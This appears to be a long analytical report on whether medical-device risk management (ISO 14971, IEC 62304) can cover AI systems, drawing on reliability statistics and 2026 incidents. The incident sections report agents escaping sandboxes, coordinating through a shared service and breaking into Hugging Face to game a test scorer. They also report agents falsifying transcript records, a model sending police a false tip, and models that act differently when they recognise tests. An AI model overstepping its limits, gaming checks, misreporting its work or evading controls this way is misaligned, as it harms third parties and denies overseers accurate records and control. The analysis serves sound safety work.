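Software is the main case in which medical device makers lack a probability estimate. BSI's *Medical device software*, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software, tells manufacturers to judge most of these risks by severity alone.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical-device software, sorted software into three classes by the worst injury it could cause and required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that it would fail. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, deleted the sentence requiring this assumption. The class now depends on the risk that remains after controls outside the software are taken into account. A drug pump's software belongs in class C, the strictest, if it could order a fatal dose, but it may move to a lower class if a separate device in the pump limits the dose.

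The Johner Institute welcomed the deletion. It believes manufacturers now have to assume that software will fail only when they choose its class, and may use realistic probabilities when they estimate risk. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's explanatory annex, where IEC (2015) advises manufacturers to set the probability of a software failure to 1 when they estimate the risk of a hazardous situation, because experts have not agreed on how to calculate that probability. Manufacturers can still estimate the probabilities of the other events in the sequence. IEC makes an exception for older software already on the market, because its record in use may provide enough evidence to estimate the probability of failure.

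The assumption is reasonable for a pump, where hardware can catch the software's mistakes, but much less useful for standalone software such as the lung-cancer assistant. If the manufacturer assumes that every reply is wrong, almost any serious harm will look unacceptable, however good the assistant is. The Johner Institute suggests that a manufacturer that follows good practice and tests nearly all its code can assume at most one failure in 100 uses, and perhaps one in 1,000 for software with a good record, but it does not derive either figure from data. Testing nearly all the code also shows little about a neural network, because a single question can run nearly all of the code while testing almost none of what the model has learned.

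The draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026).

### The Therac-25

Device makers have also badly underestimated the chance of software failure, rather than assuming it was certain. In the 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 Therac-25 radiotherapy machines in the United States and Canada. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable first had to move into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose. AECL's earlier machines had physical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and reused some code from the earlier machines.

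*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, describes the fault tree that AECL, the machine's manufacturer, produced for its 1983 safety analysis. The fault tree gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. AECL justified neither number. It had left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that it had tested the software extensively, so the figures apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer.

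Six known overdoses followed:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | A woman felt intense heat during treatment. She later lost her breast and the use of her arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | The machine kept stopping and indicated that it had given no dose, so the operator kept restarting it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | A woman developed striped burns. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them |
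| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A man received roughly 100 times his prescribed dose and died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A man received an overdose to the face and died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A man received an overdose and died in April |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, so they changed the design. They claimed this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but four of its six overdoses happened after the change.

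Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator to find the cause. She had typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electrons. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th step, and the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

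No test of the computer's parts would have revealed either bug. The Tyler accidents became more likely as the operator got better at her job, because their probability depended on how fast she typed.

### What a clean record can prove

The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before its first accident. That record may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and statisticians can use a simple calculation called the rule of three to work out how much it shows.

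Suppose that every use has the same unknown probability of failure, *p*, and that the uses are independent. The probability of *n* uses in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% upper bound, find the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

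*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the probability of an overdose were above 0.6% per patient, a run of 500 patients without one would happen less than one time in 20. The clean record in Tyler was therefore consistent with an overdose for one patient in 170, and was far too short to confirm AECL's figure of 4 in a billion.

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a manufacturer needs about 3 million uses without a failure. If hospitals used a pump 2 million times a year, this would take 18 months. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 / *n*, where *n* is the number of uses, so the manufacturer would need about 4.7 million uses instead.

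The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or 340 years for 1,000 machines.

### Two proofs that testing is not enough

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid the long tests needed to show that a system rarely fails. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing it would take more than a century, even with 10,000 copies running at once.

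Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. If three programs each fail independently once in 10,000 uses, any given pair will fail together only once in 100 million uses. But engineers first have to show that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli found that this would take about as much testing as measuring the rare failures directly. In an earlier experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs through a million tests and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

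Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should assign a probability of *t* / (*t* + *s*) to another *s* hours without one. The chance of another *t* failure-free hours is therefore 50%. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is only about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who is confident of the million hours must have had most of that confidence before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including experience with similar products and mathematical proofs, and concluded that it could not justify that confidence either.

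Airliners nevertheless have an excellent record, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers can justify confidence in them. If examining the design closely before testing makes engineers 95% confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without one. Engineers also don't have to justify the fleet's whole life at once. A test of 10,000 hours can justify the first 100,000 hours of flying, and that experience helps to justify the following year. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, accepts this reasoning only where the prior confidence is well founded. He also points out that the earliest users bear more risk.

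AI developers can't easily get this tenfold gain, because examining a neural network's design does not reveal what the network has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for now, and without it developers have little more to rely on than the rule of three.

### What general AI adds

A popular chatbot is used far more often than an airliner. At 10 million sessions a day, it would complete 3 million in about seven hours. But the rule counts only uses that cause no harm, and reviewers often cannot see harm that happens after a session ends.

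Even if the developer could check every session, its estimate could stop holding as people change what they use the chatbot for. Suppose it checks 3 million sessions, finds no harm, and concludes that harm occurs less than once in a million uses. Only 30,000 of those sessions, or 1%, were about medicine, so the bound for medical questions is 1 in 10,000. If medical questions later grow to half of all sessions, the overall risk could be about 1 in 20,000, fifty times the original bound, even though the model has not changed. The Good–Turing estimate also fails when use changes. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products. Its developer typically does not know where customers will deploy it, so it cannot draw test questions at random from their future use.

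The model also changes. IEC advises manufacturers that modify old software to consider whether the changes invalidate its record of safe operation. Further training can alter a language model's answers on subjects unrelated to the update's purpose. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

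Every copy of a model also has the same flaws. When a valve sticks in one hospital's pump, the valves in other hospitals usually keep working, but a model that gives the wrong dose for a rare drug may do so for every patient who asks. Running 1,000 copies on the same 3,000 questions therefore provides far fewer than 3 million independent trials. Checking answers with another company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

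### When the model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike a pump, a language model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

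A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and they could not say how much. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models distinguished tests from deployment more often than before.

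A model's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem than the others, because running a longer test does not help. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3 million trials without a failure may show only how it behaves when tested. It is worthwhile to make tests more realistic or sample from real sessions, but it would be unsafe to let a model attempt a catastrophic action in real use to measure how often it does so.

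### Putting numbers on advanced AI

Some researchers have tried to estimate these risks by dividing them into steps. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, did this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers built nine models, each for a particular kind of attack, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

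A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $24 million. The analysts don't know any of these figures exactly, so they give each one a range. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation.

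SaferAI's researchers obtained their ranges partly from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged what a model's score on hacking tests implied about real attacks. The researchers also used language models to simulate experts. Overall, they found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and widened the range of targets, though the reasons varied by type of attack.

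The method makes each assumption visible, so a critic who doubts the 8% can replace it and recalculate. Its weakest step is the one from test scores to real attacks, because solving a hacking puzzle doesn't show that a model can break into a company whose staff are trying to stop it. Simulated experts do little to make this step more reliable, because they have no experience of their own and may share one another's mistakes.

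*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers combine the failure rates of parts into the probability of an accident. In the adapted version, assessors go through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place each harm in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. Bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but they don't make up for missing data. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a pump fails, while the assessor of a new AI system often has to rely on judgement, so a likelihood estimate may still be a guess even when it is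 carefully documented.

Estimates of AI risk can differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert on AI risk gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups hardly moved closer together after months of exchanging arguments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that such forecasts are based on neither comparable past events nor an established theory. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on human extinction, so a good record on elections may not carry over.

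Their objection has less force against models of cybercrime. Carlucci and colleagues explain that cyber misuse is easier to quantify than loss of control because analysts can draw on decades of data about real attackers and on ATT&CK, a public catalogue by the nonprofit MITRE that divides attacks into standard steps. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps, and no catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate a rate. Tests of what models tend to do, as opposed to what they can do, are still too immature to supply the missing figures.

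The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that one is unlikely. If people had used capable agents for three years without a catastrophic loss of control, and each year counted as a trial, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 100% a year. Counting hours instead would make the bound far lower, but hours of harmless office work are little evidence about agents with more ability and more access. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, while calling their figures speculative, that existential risks might demand a failure rate as low as 10<sup>−12</sup>. If that is a rate per hour, showing it by the same rule would take about 340 million years of testing without a failure.

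Developers can collect data on events less serious than a catastrophe, such as how often an agent tries to get around a restriction. Aviation authorities learn a great deal from incidents that don't end in a crash, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend similar early warnings for AI. A rise in the number of attempts would be a good reason to stop and investigate. To convert that number into the probability of a catastrophe, an analyst would also need to know how often such an attempt succeeds and how often people then fail to regain control.

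## Agents that choose their own means

An agent that looks for a way around a restriction violates the fifth assumption behind ISO 14971, that the source of a hazard does not respond to the controls on it. Unlike a bubble in a pump's tubing, an agent may try another path when one is blocked, so a control may not work as reliably in use as it did in tests.

The argument against relying on a list of hazards here has three premises:

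1. The agent selects the means by which it pursues its task.
2. The more tools and skill it has, the more means it can choose from.
3. A control on one means shifts its choice to another.

If all three are true, a developer who blocks dangerous methods one at a time will change what the agent does but may not make it safer.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the third premise. Suppose agents reach a forbidden website 100 times a month, 90 times by one route and 10 times by others. The developer blocks the main route. If agents behaved like bubbles, 10 visits a month would remain. If 80% of the blocked attempts move to another route that works, 82 remain. In general, if *s* is the share of attempts that the control blocks and *d* is the share of those that succeed by another route, then

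remaining fraction = 1 − *s* × (1 − *d*)

For a pump, *d* is zero. A developer can measure *s* for an agent by testing the control, but *d* depends on which other routes exist and how long the agent keeps trying, and *d* changes whenever the developer blocks another route.

Two sets of incidents from 2026 provide evidence about the premises.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to see the models' full ability.

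Some agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated their behavior with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

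The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way, because the flaw they had to use did not give access to the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into another company's systems partly to get around this check, which OpenAI was not using. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and found that 97 had shown interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it.

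Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started an investigation, and on July 20 the two companies found they had been looking at the same stolen credentials.

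The main sequence of events is well supported, because OpenAI's own account matches it, but the counts of agents' motives are less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their questions and could redact their report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR expects that some errors remain.

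### Claude and the police tip form

The second set of incidents involves Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic ran a test on July 18 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude used the form to report seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site had not given a description.

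A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the test.

Anthropic's instructions forbade Claude to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. This short list of hazards had a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic's October report also described Claude models exploiting flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The company switched off live internet access for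 all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Anthropic had already disclosed another kind of incident in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three models had compromised three organisations' systems during hacking exercises. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These cases are weak evidence that agents evade controls, because the barrier was missing and the models had been told to attack, but they show that a developer can be wrong about whether a control is in place.

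### Do agents switch when something blocks them?

The first premise is true in both sets of incidents. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other means. The agents discussed this rule at length and kept looking for alternatives. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Claude Haiku had more freedom because it also chose the task.

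The second premise is also well supported, though tools and skill contribute in different ways. Claude could fill in a web form, which takes little skill, because it had access to live pages. OpenAI's agents needed much more skill because they exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about. An analyst could have written that the package service might have unknown flaws, but could not have listed them.

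More skill might also make an agent better at recognising when to stop. METR found one agent that identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. When another proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Yet the third agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and worked out how to extract data with them. Such restraint was also rare, as more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

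The best evidence for the third premise comes from the week before the attack. In May and June, agents had used the package service to exchange notes and reach the internet. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the paths it knew about. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Testing resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, an agent reached the public internet, and by that afternoon agents were exchanging messages by a new method. The repairs stopped the old methods, but the behaviour returned after about a day.

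This was not a clean experiment, because the July agents were new runs and many used a model that OpenAI had trained while the old routes were open. They may have been probing the service out of habit, without noticing that anybody had closed a path. But OpenAI also describes one agent that did switch routes. On July 9 it tried to reach the internet, ran into network controls, and then got out another way.

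Training can produce the same shift more slowly, even if no agent plans it, much as antibiotics leave behind the bacteria that resist them. OpenAI has fixed most of the shortcuts it has seen models use to earn reward without doing a task properly, but training reinforced the ones it missed because they still earned reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

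Some evidence goes the other way. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials on July 13, a few of the remaining agents noticed and waited for access to return. Most of the others had already stopped running, so this shows little about what a determined group would have done. Better counterevidence comes from a test that OpenAI built afterwards to measure how often its models compromise systems outside a task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. These safeguards reduce the number of attempts and do not depend on blocking any particular route.

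OpenAI could also have reduced the attempts by removing impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. The people who built ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have removed them before July. This would not have solved the problem completely, because agents in ordinary use will also meet tasks they cannot finish.

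### What a hazard list would have contained

OpenAI's list already included the broadest item, unauthorised network activity, which its sandbox controls were designed to prevent, among other things. There was also public evidence that agents overstep their permissions. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes an earlier disclosure by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and had aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like digital keys. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

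Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had its own, more specific warnings and missed or failed to act on several of them. In May an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff decided they did not need to stop it.

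The full scenario was much harder to foresee. An analyst would have had to predict that agents with impossible tasks would find one another, divide up the work, wrongly expect a check on their methods, and break into Hugging Face for clues about that check. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a member of the team that runs the forum drew a similar distinction. The commenter had expected ruthless behaviour in pursuit of an arbitrary goal, but had no accurate predictions about details such as agents persuading others to give up their own chances for the group. The distinction seems right, because nobody appears to have written down the full scenario, although people had foreseen this category of behaviour.

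The table below shows what a developer could have done with descriptions at different levels of detail.

| Description | Control it supports | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet during a test | Remove every direct or indirect connection, and stop the run if anything gets out | Agents lose useful services, and staff may overlook a connection |
| Agents exchange messages through a service they share | Give each agent its own copy of the service | Agents may share something else |
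| Agents use the flaw they found in June | Repair that flaw | Every other flaw remains |
| An agent sends false information to a real organisation | Let agents read live pages but send nothing | Developers cannot test how agents complete real forms |
| An agent sends the police a false homicide tip | Block police tip forms | Every other form remains |

A specific scenario was more useful than a category for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the developer could see from it what to fix. But when an agent chooses its own means, the most specific descriptions lead to the controls that are easiest to get around, such as OpenAI's repairs on July 5 and 6. After July 20, OpenAI acted on the broader description by removing the package service from the environment and denying outside connections.

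A broad hazard description helps only if the developer has somewhere to put the control. "An agent causes harm to a third party" would cover everything in both incidents, but a developer has no single place to block it. "An agent sends something to an outside system" is nearly as broad, and a developer can limit that at the edge of the network.

Detailed scenarios are still useful for testing. In introducing case studies of agents that act against their users' instructions, Anthropic researchers argue that concrete examples let developers measure similar failures and build targeted safeguards. OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident this way when it built its new test. A developer can run such a scenario against every new model, but a pass doesn't show whether the model would take routes the scenario left out.

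### What security engineering offers

Security engineers have always dealt with hazards that respond to controls. A burglar who finds the door locked may try a window, so a lock may prevent fewer burglaries than the number that used to come through the door. Security engineers therefore start from what they need to protect and assume that attackers will find flaws the engineers missed. They give each person or program only the access it needs, use several layers of controls, and hire people to attack the system before real attackers do.

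OpenAI drew many of the same lessons from July. It warns in its report that agents can combine weaknesses into paths that someone assessing each weakness separately may not see. This is a problem for a risk management file that gives each hazard its own row and estimate. An exposed password and a flaw in a data-processing service could each look tolerable alone, but an agent that found both could take over a server.

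Several layers of control help, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63

The controls are much more effective if someone notices the early failures and stops the run. If staff end the run after 20 attempts, the chance of an escape is about 2%. OpenAI's staff had an alarm of this kind on June 27 but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic has automated part of this decision. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

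The comparison with human attackers fails in several ways. Security engineers can usually guess what an attacker wants, such as money or secrets, but an engineer at Hugging Face who listed possible attackers would have had little reason to include software trying to pass another company's test. Security engineers also try to keep attackers out, whereas developers deliberately give an agent access and tools. An employee with the same access might be a better comparison, but the threat of dismissal or prison restrains many employees and does little to restrain an agent whose run is about to end.

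Other differences between agents and burglars favour the developer, which can retrain its agents, give them better instructions and read much of their reasoning. OpenAI believes that the monitoring it introduced after the break-in, which examines agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before it happened. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the system after it knew what to look for.

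The developer also cannot assume its records are accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, the agents altered evidence that a safety team might later rely on.

Security engineering also does not provide the estimate that ISO 14971 calls for of P1, the probability of the hazardous situation. If a team attacks its own system for a month and fails, it learns that those attacks failed with its skill and time, but not how likely a more capable agent is to fail too. A developer can use these methods to reduce the risk of an escape and still have no good estimate of P1.

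### Many agents together

An analyst who examined ExploitGym one agent at a time would have missed much of the danger in July. If each of 10,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, about ten will escape. If the agents can share what they find, one discovery may let all of them escape. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. The next day the agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents were working on the attack.

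This also limits how much harm OpenAI can expect its hundredfold reduction in attempts to prevent. If agents work alone, a hundredth as many attackers should do roughly a hundredth of the harm, but if they share discoveries, the few that still attack may recruit or equip the rest.

Groups of agents can also preserve knowledge after one of them stops running. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to others. On July 19, after the original agents had been stopped, agents running on a different model found material the original ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

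The least predictable behaviour was self-sacrifice. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the others. An analyst might reasonably have assumed that each agent would try to pass. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. A budget limit would normally restrain a lone agent by ending its run, but in this case it also gave the group agents that had little to lose by failing.

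OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, but not to organise attacks. It believes they generalised from this tool to other channels. The hazard therefore came partly from a feature that worked, so a list of ways the tool could fail would not have included it.

METR reports that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied, and that they sometimes overwrote one another's work or started experiments after giving others only about 40 seconds to object. But together they did some things that no agent could have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer handles that answer. Agents could use the message board to get information about the scoring to others that were still running.

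Listing these interactions in advance would be hopeless, since 1,200 agents form more than 700,000 pairs and the important events often involved dozens of agents at once. A developer can instead control the channels through which agents communicate. After the incident, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. But agents can replace one channel with another. In July, while most of them were using the main board, some were also passing files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face itself.

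## Which AI systems the method still covers

An agent with a command line breaks nearly every assumption behind ISO 14971, but many AI systems on sale today satisfy them almost as well as an infusion pump does. To find where the method stops working, it helps to compare the pump with six kinds of AI system:

- A locked image classifier sorts X-rays into a few categories and does not change after release.
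- A retrained classifier does the same job, but its manufacturer updates it with images from the hospitals that use it.
- A foundation model with fixed labels is a general model inside software that allows only a few answers, like the version of the lung-cancer assistant that can display only three results.
- A medical language model with free text is the original lung-cancer assistant, which answers whatever a doctor types.
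- A general assistant is a chatbot such as ChatGPT.
- An agent with tools has a web browser and a command line.

| System | The use has bounds | People can list the hazards | Harm comes from departures from a specification | The manufacturer can estimate the risk | The hazard does not respond to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pump | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Locked image classifier | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
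| Retrained classifier | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Foundation model with fixed labels | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Medical language model with free text | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| General assistant | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Agent with tools | No | No | Partly | No | No |

"Mostly" means that engineers can rely on the assumption if they allow for exceptions. "Partly" means that they would need a lot of extra evidence before relying on it. All of these ratings are judgements, and several are borderline.

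The column on specifications hardly distinguishes the AI systems, because each can do harm by meeting its specification or by departing from it. ISO 14971 also depends less on this column's assumption than on the others, so the other four columns matter more.

### Retraining a classifier

A retrained classifier does the same task as a locked one, but its manufacturer may struggle to keep the risk estimates up to date. ISO distinguishes planned retraining, in which the manufacturer collects patient data and updates the model from time to time, from continuous learning, in which the model changes with each new patient.

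Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its classifier misses fewer than 1% of large tumours. By the rule of three, the classifier must detect about 300 large tumours in a row without a miss. If the participating hospitals confirm 25 such tumours a month, the test takes a year. A manufacturer that retrains its model every two years can then rely on the result for another year. If the model learns from every patient, it will have changed thousands of times before the test ends.

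The manufacturer could instead store 300 X-rays of large tumours and test every new version on them overnight. This is a good control, so the table's entry is "partly" rather than "no". But as hospitals buy new scanners, the stored images gradually stop resembling the ones the classifier receives. Also, if engineers test hundreds of versions and keep whichever scores best, they will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance.

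Retraining can also make a hazard change in response to a control. Suppose a radiologist checks only the X-rays that the classifier flags. If the classifier misses a tumour, the hospital records the lung as healthy, and the next round of retraining teaches the classifier to miss similar tumours. Errors that the radiologist never sees will become more common, even though the classifier is not evading anyone. The hospital can largely prevent this by having the radiologist also read a random sample of the unflagged X-rays, and by correcting its records when a patient later turns out to have cancer.

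### From three answers to free text

The foundation model with fixed labels gets the same entries as the locked classifier, but its manufacturer has two additional problems. The first is testing. ISO defines test data as separate from training data, since a model can score well on images it was trained on and still fail on new ones. A company that buys a foundation model may be unable to confirm this separation. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that the training collections are often so large that even the model's developers cannot know everything in them. The company can avoid this problem by testing on X-rays that hospitals took after the model's training ended.

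The second problem is that the supplier may replace the model with a newer one. The company can keep a fixed version or repeat its tests before switching. Neither problem changes what the product is for or what it can display.

The entries are right only if the software sends the model an X-ray and a fixed question. If it also sends the doctor's notes, a remark such as "previous scan normal" might sway the result, and nobody could list every remark a doctor might write.

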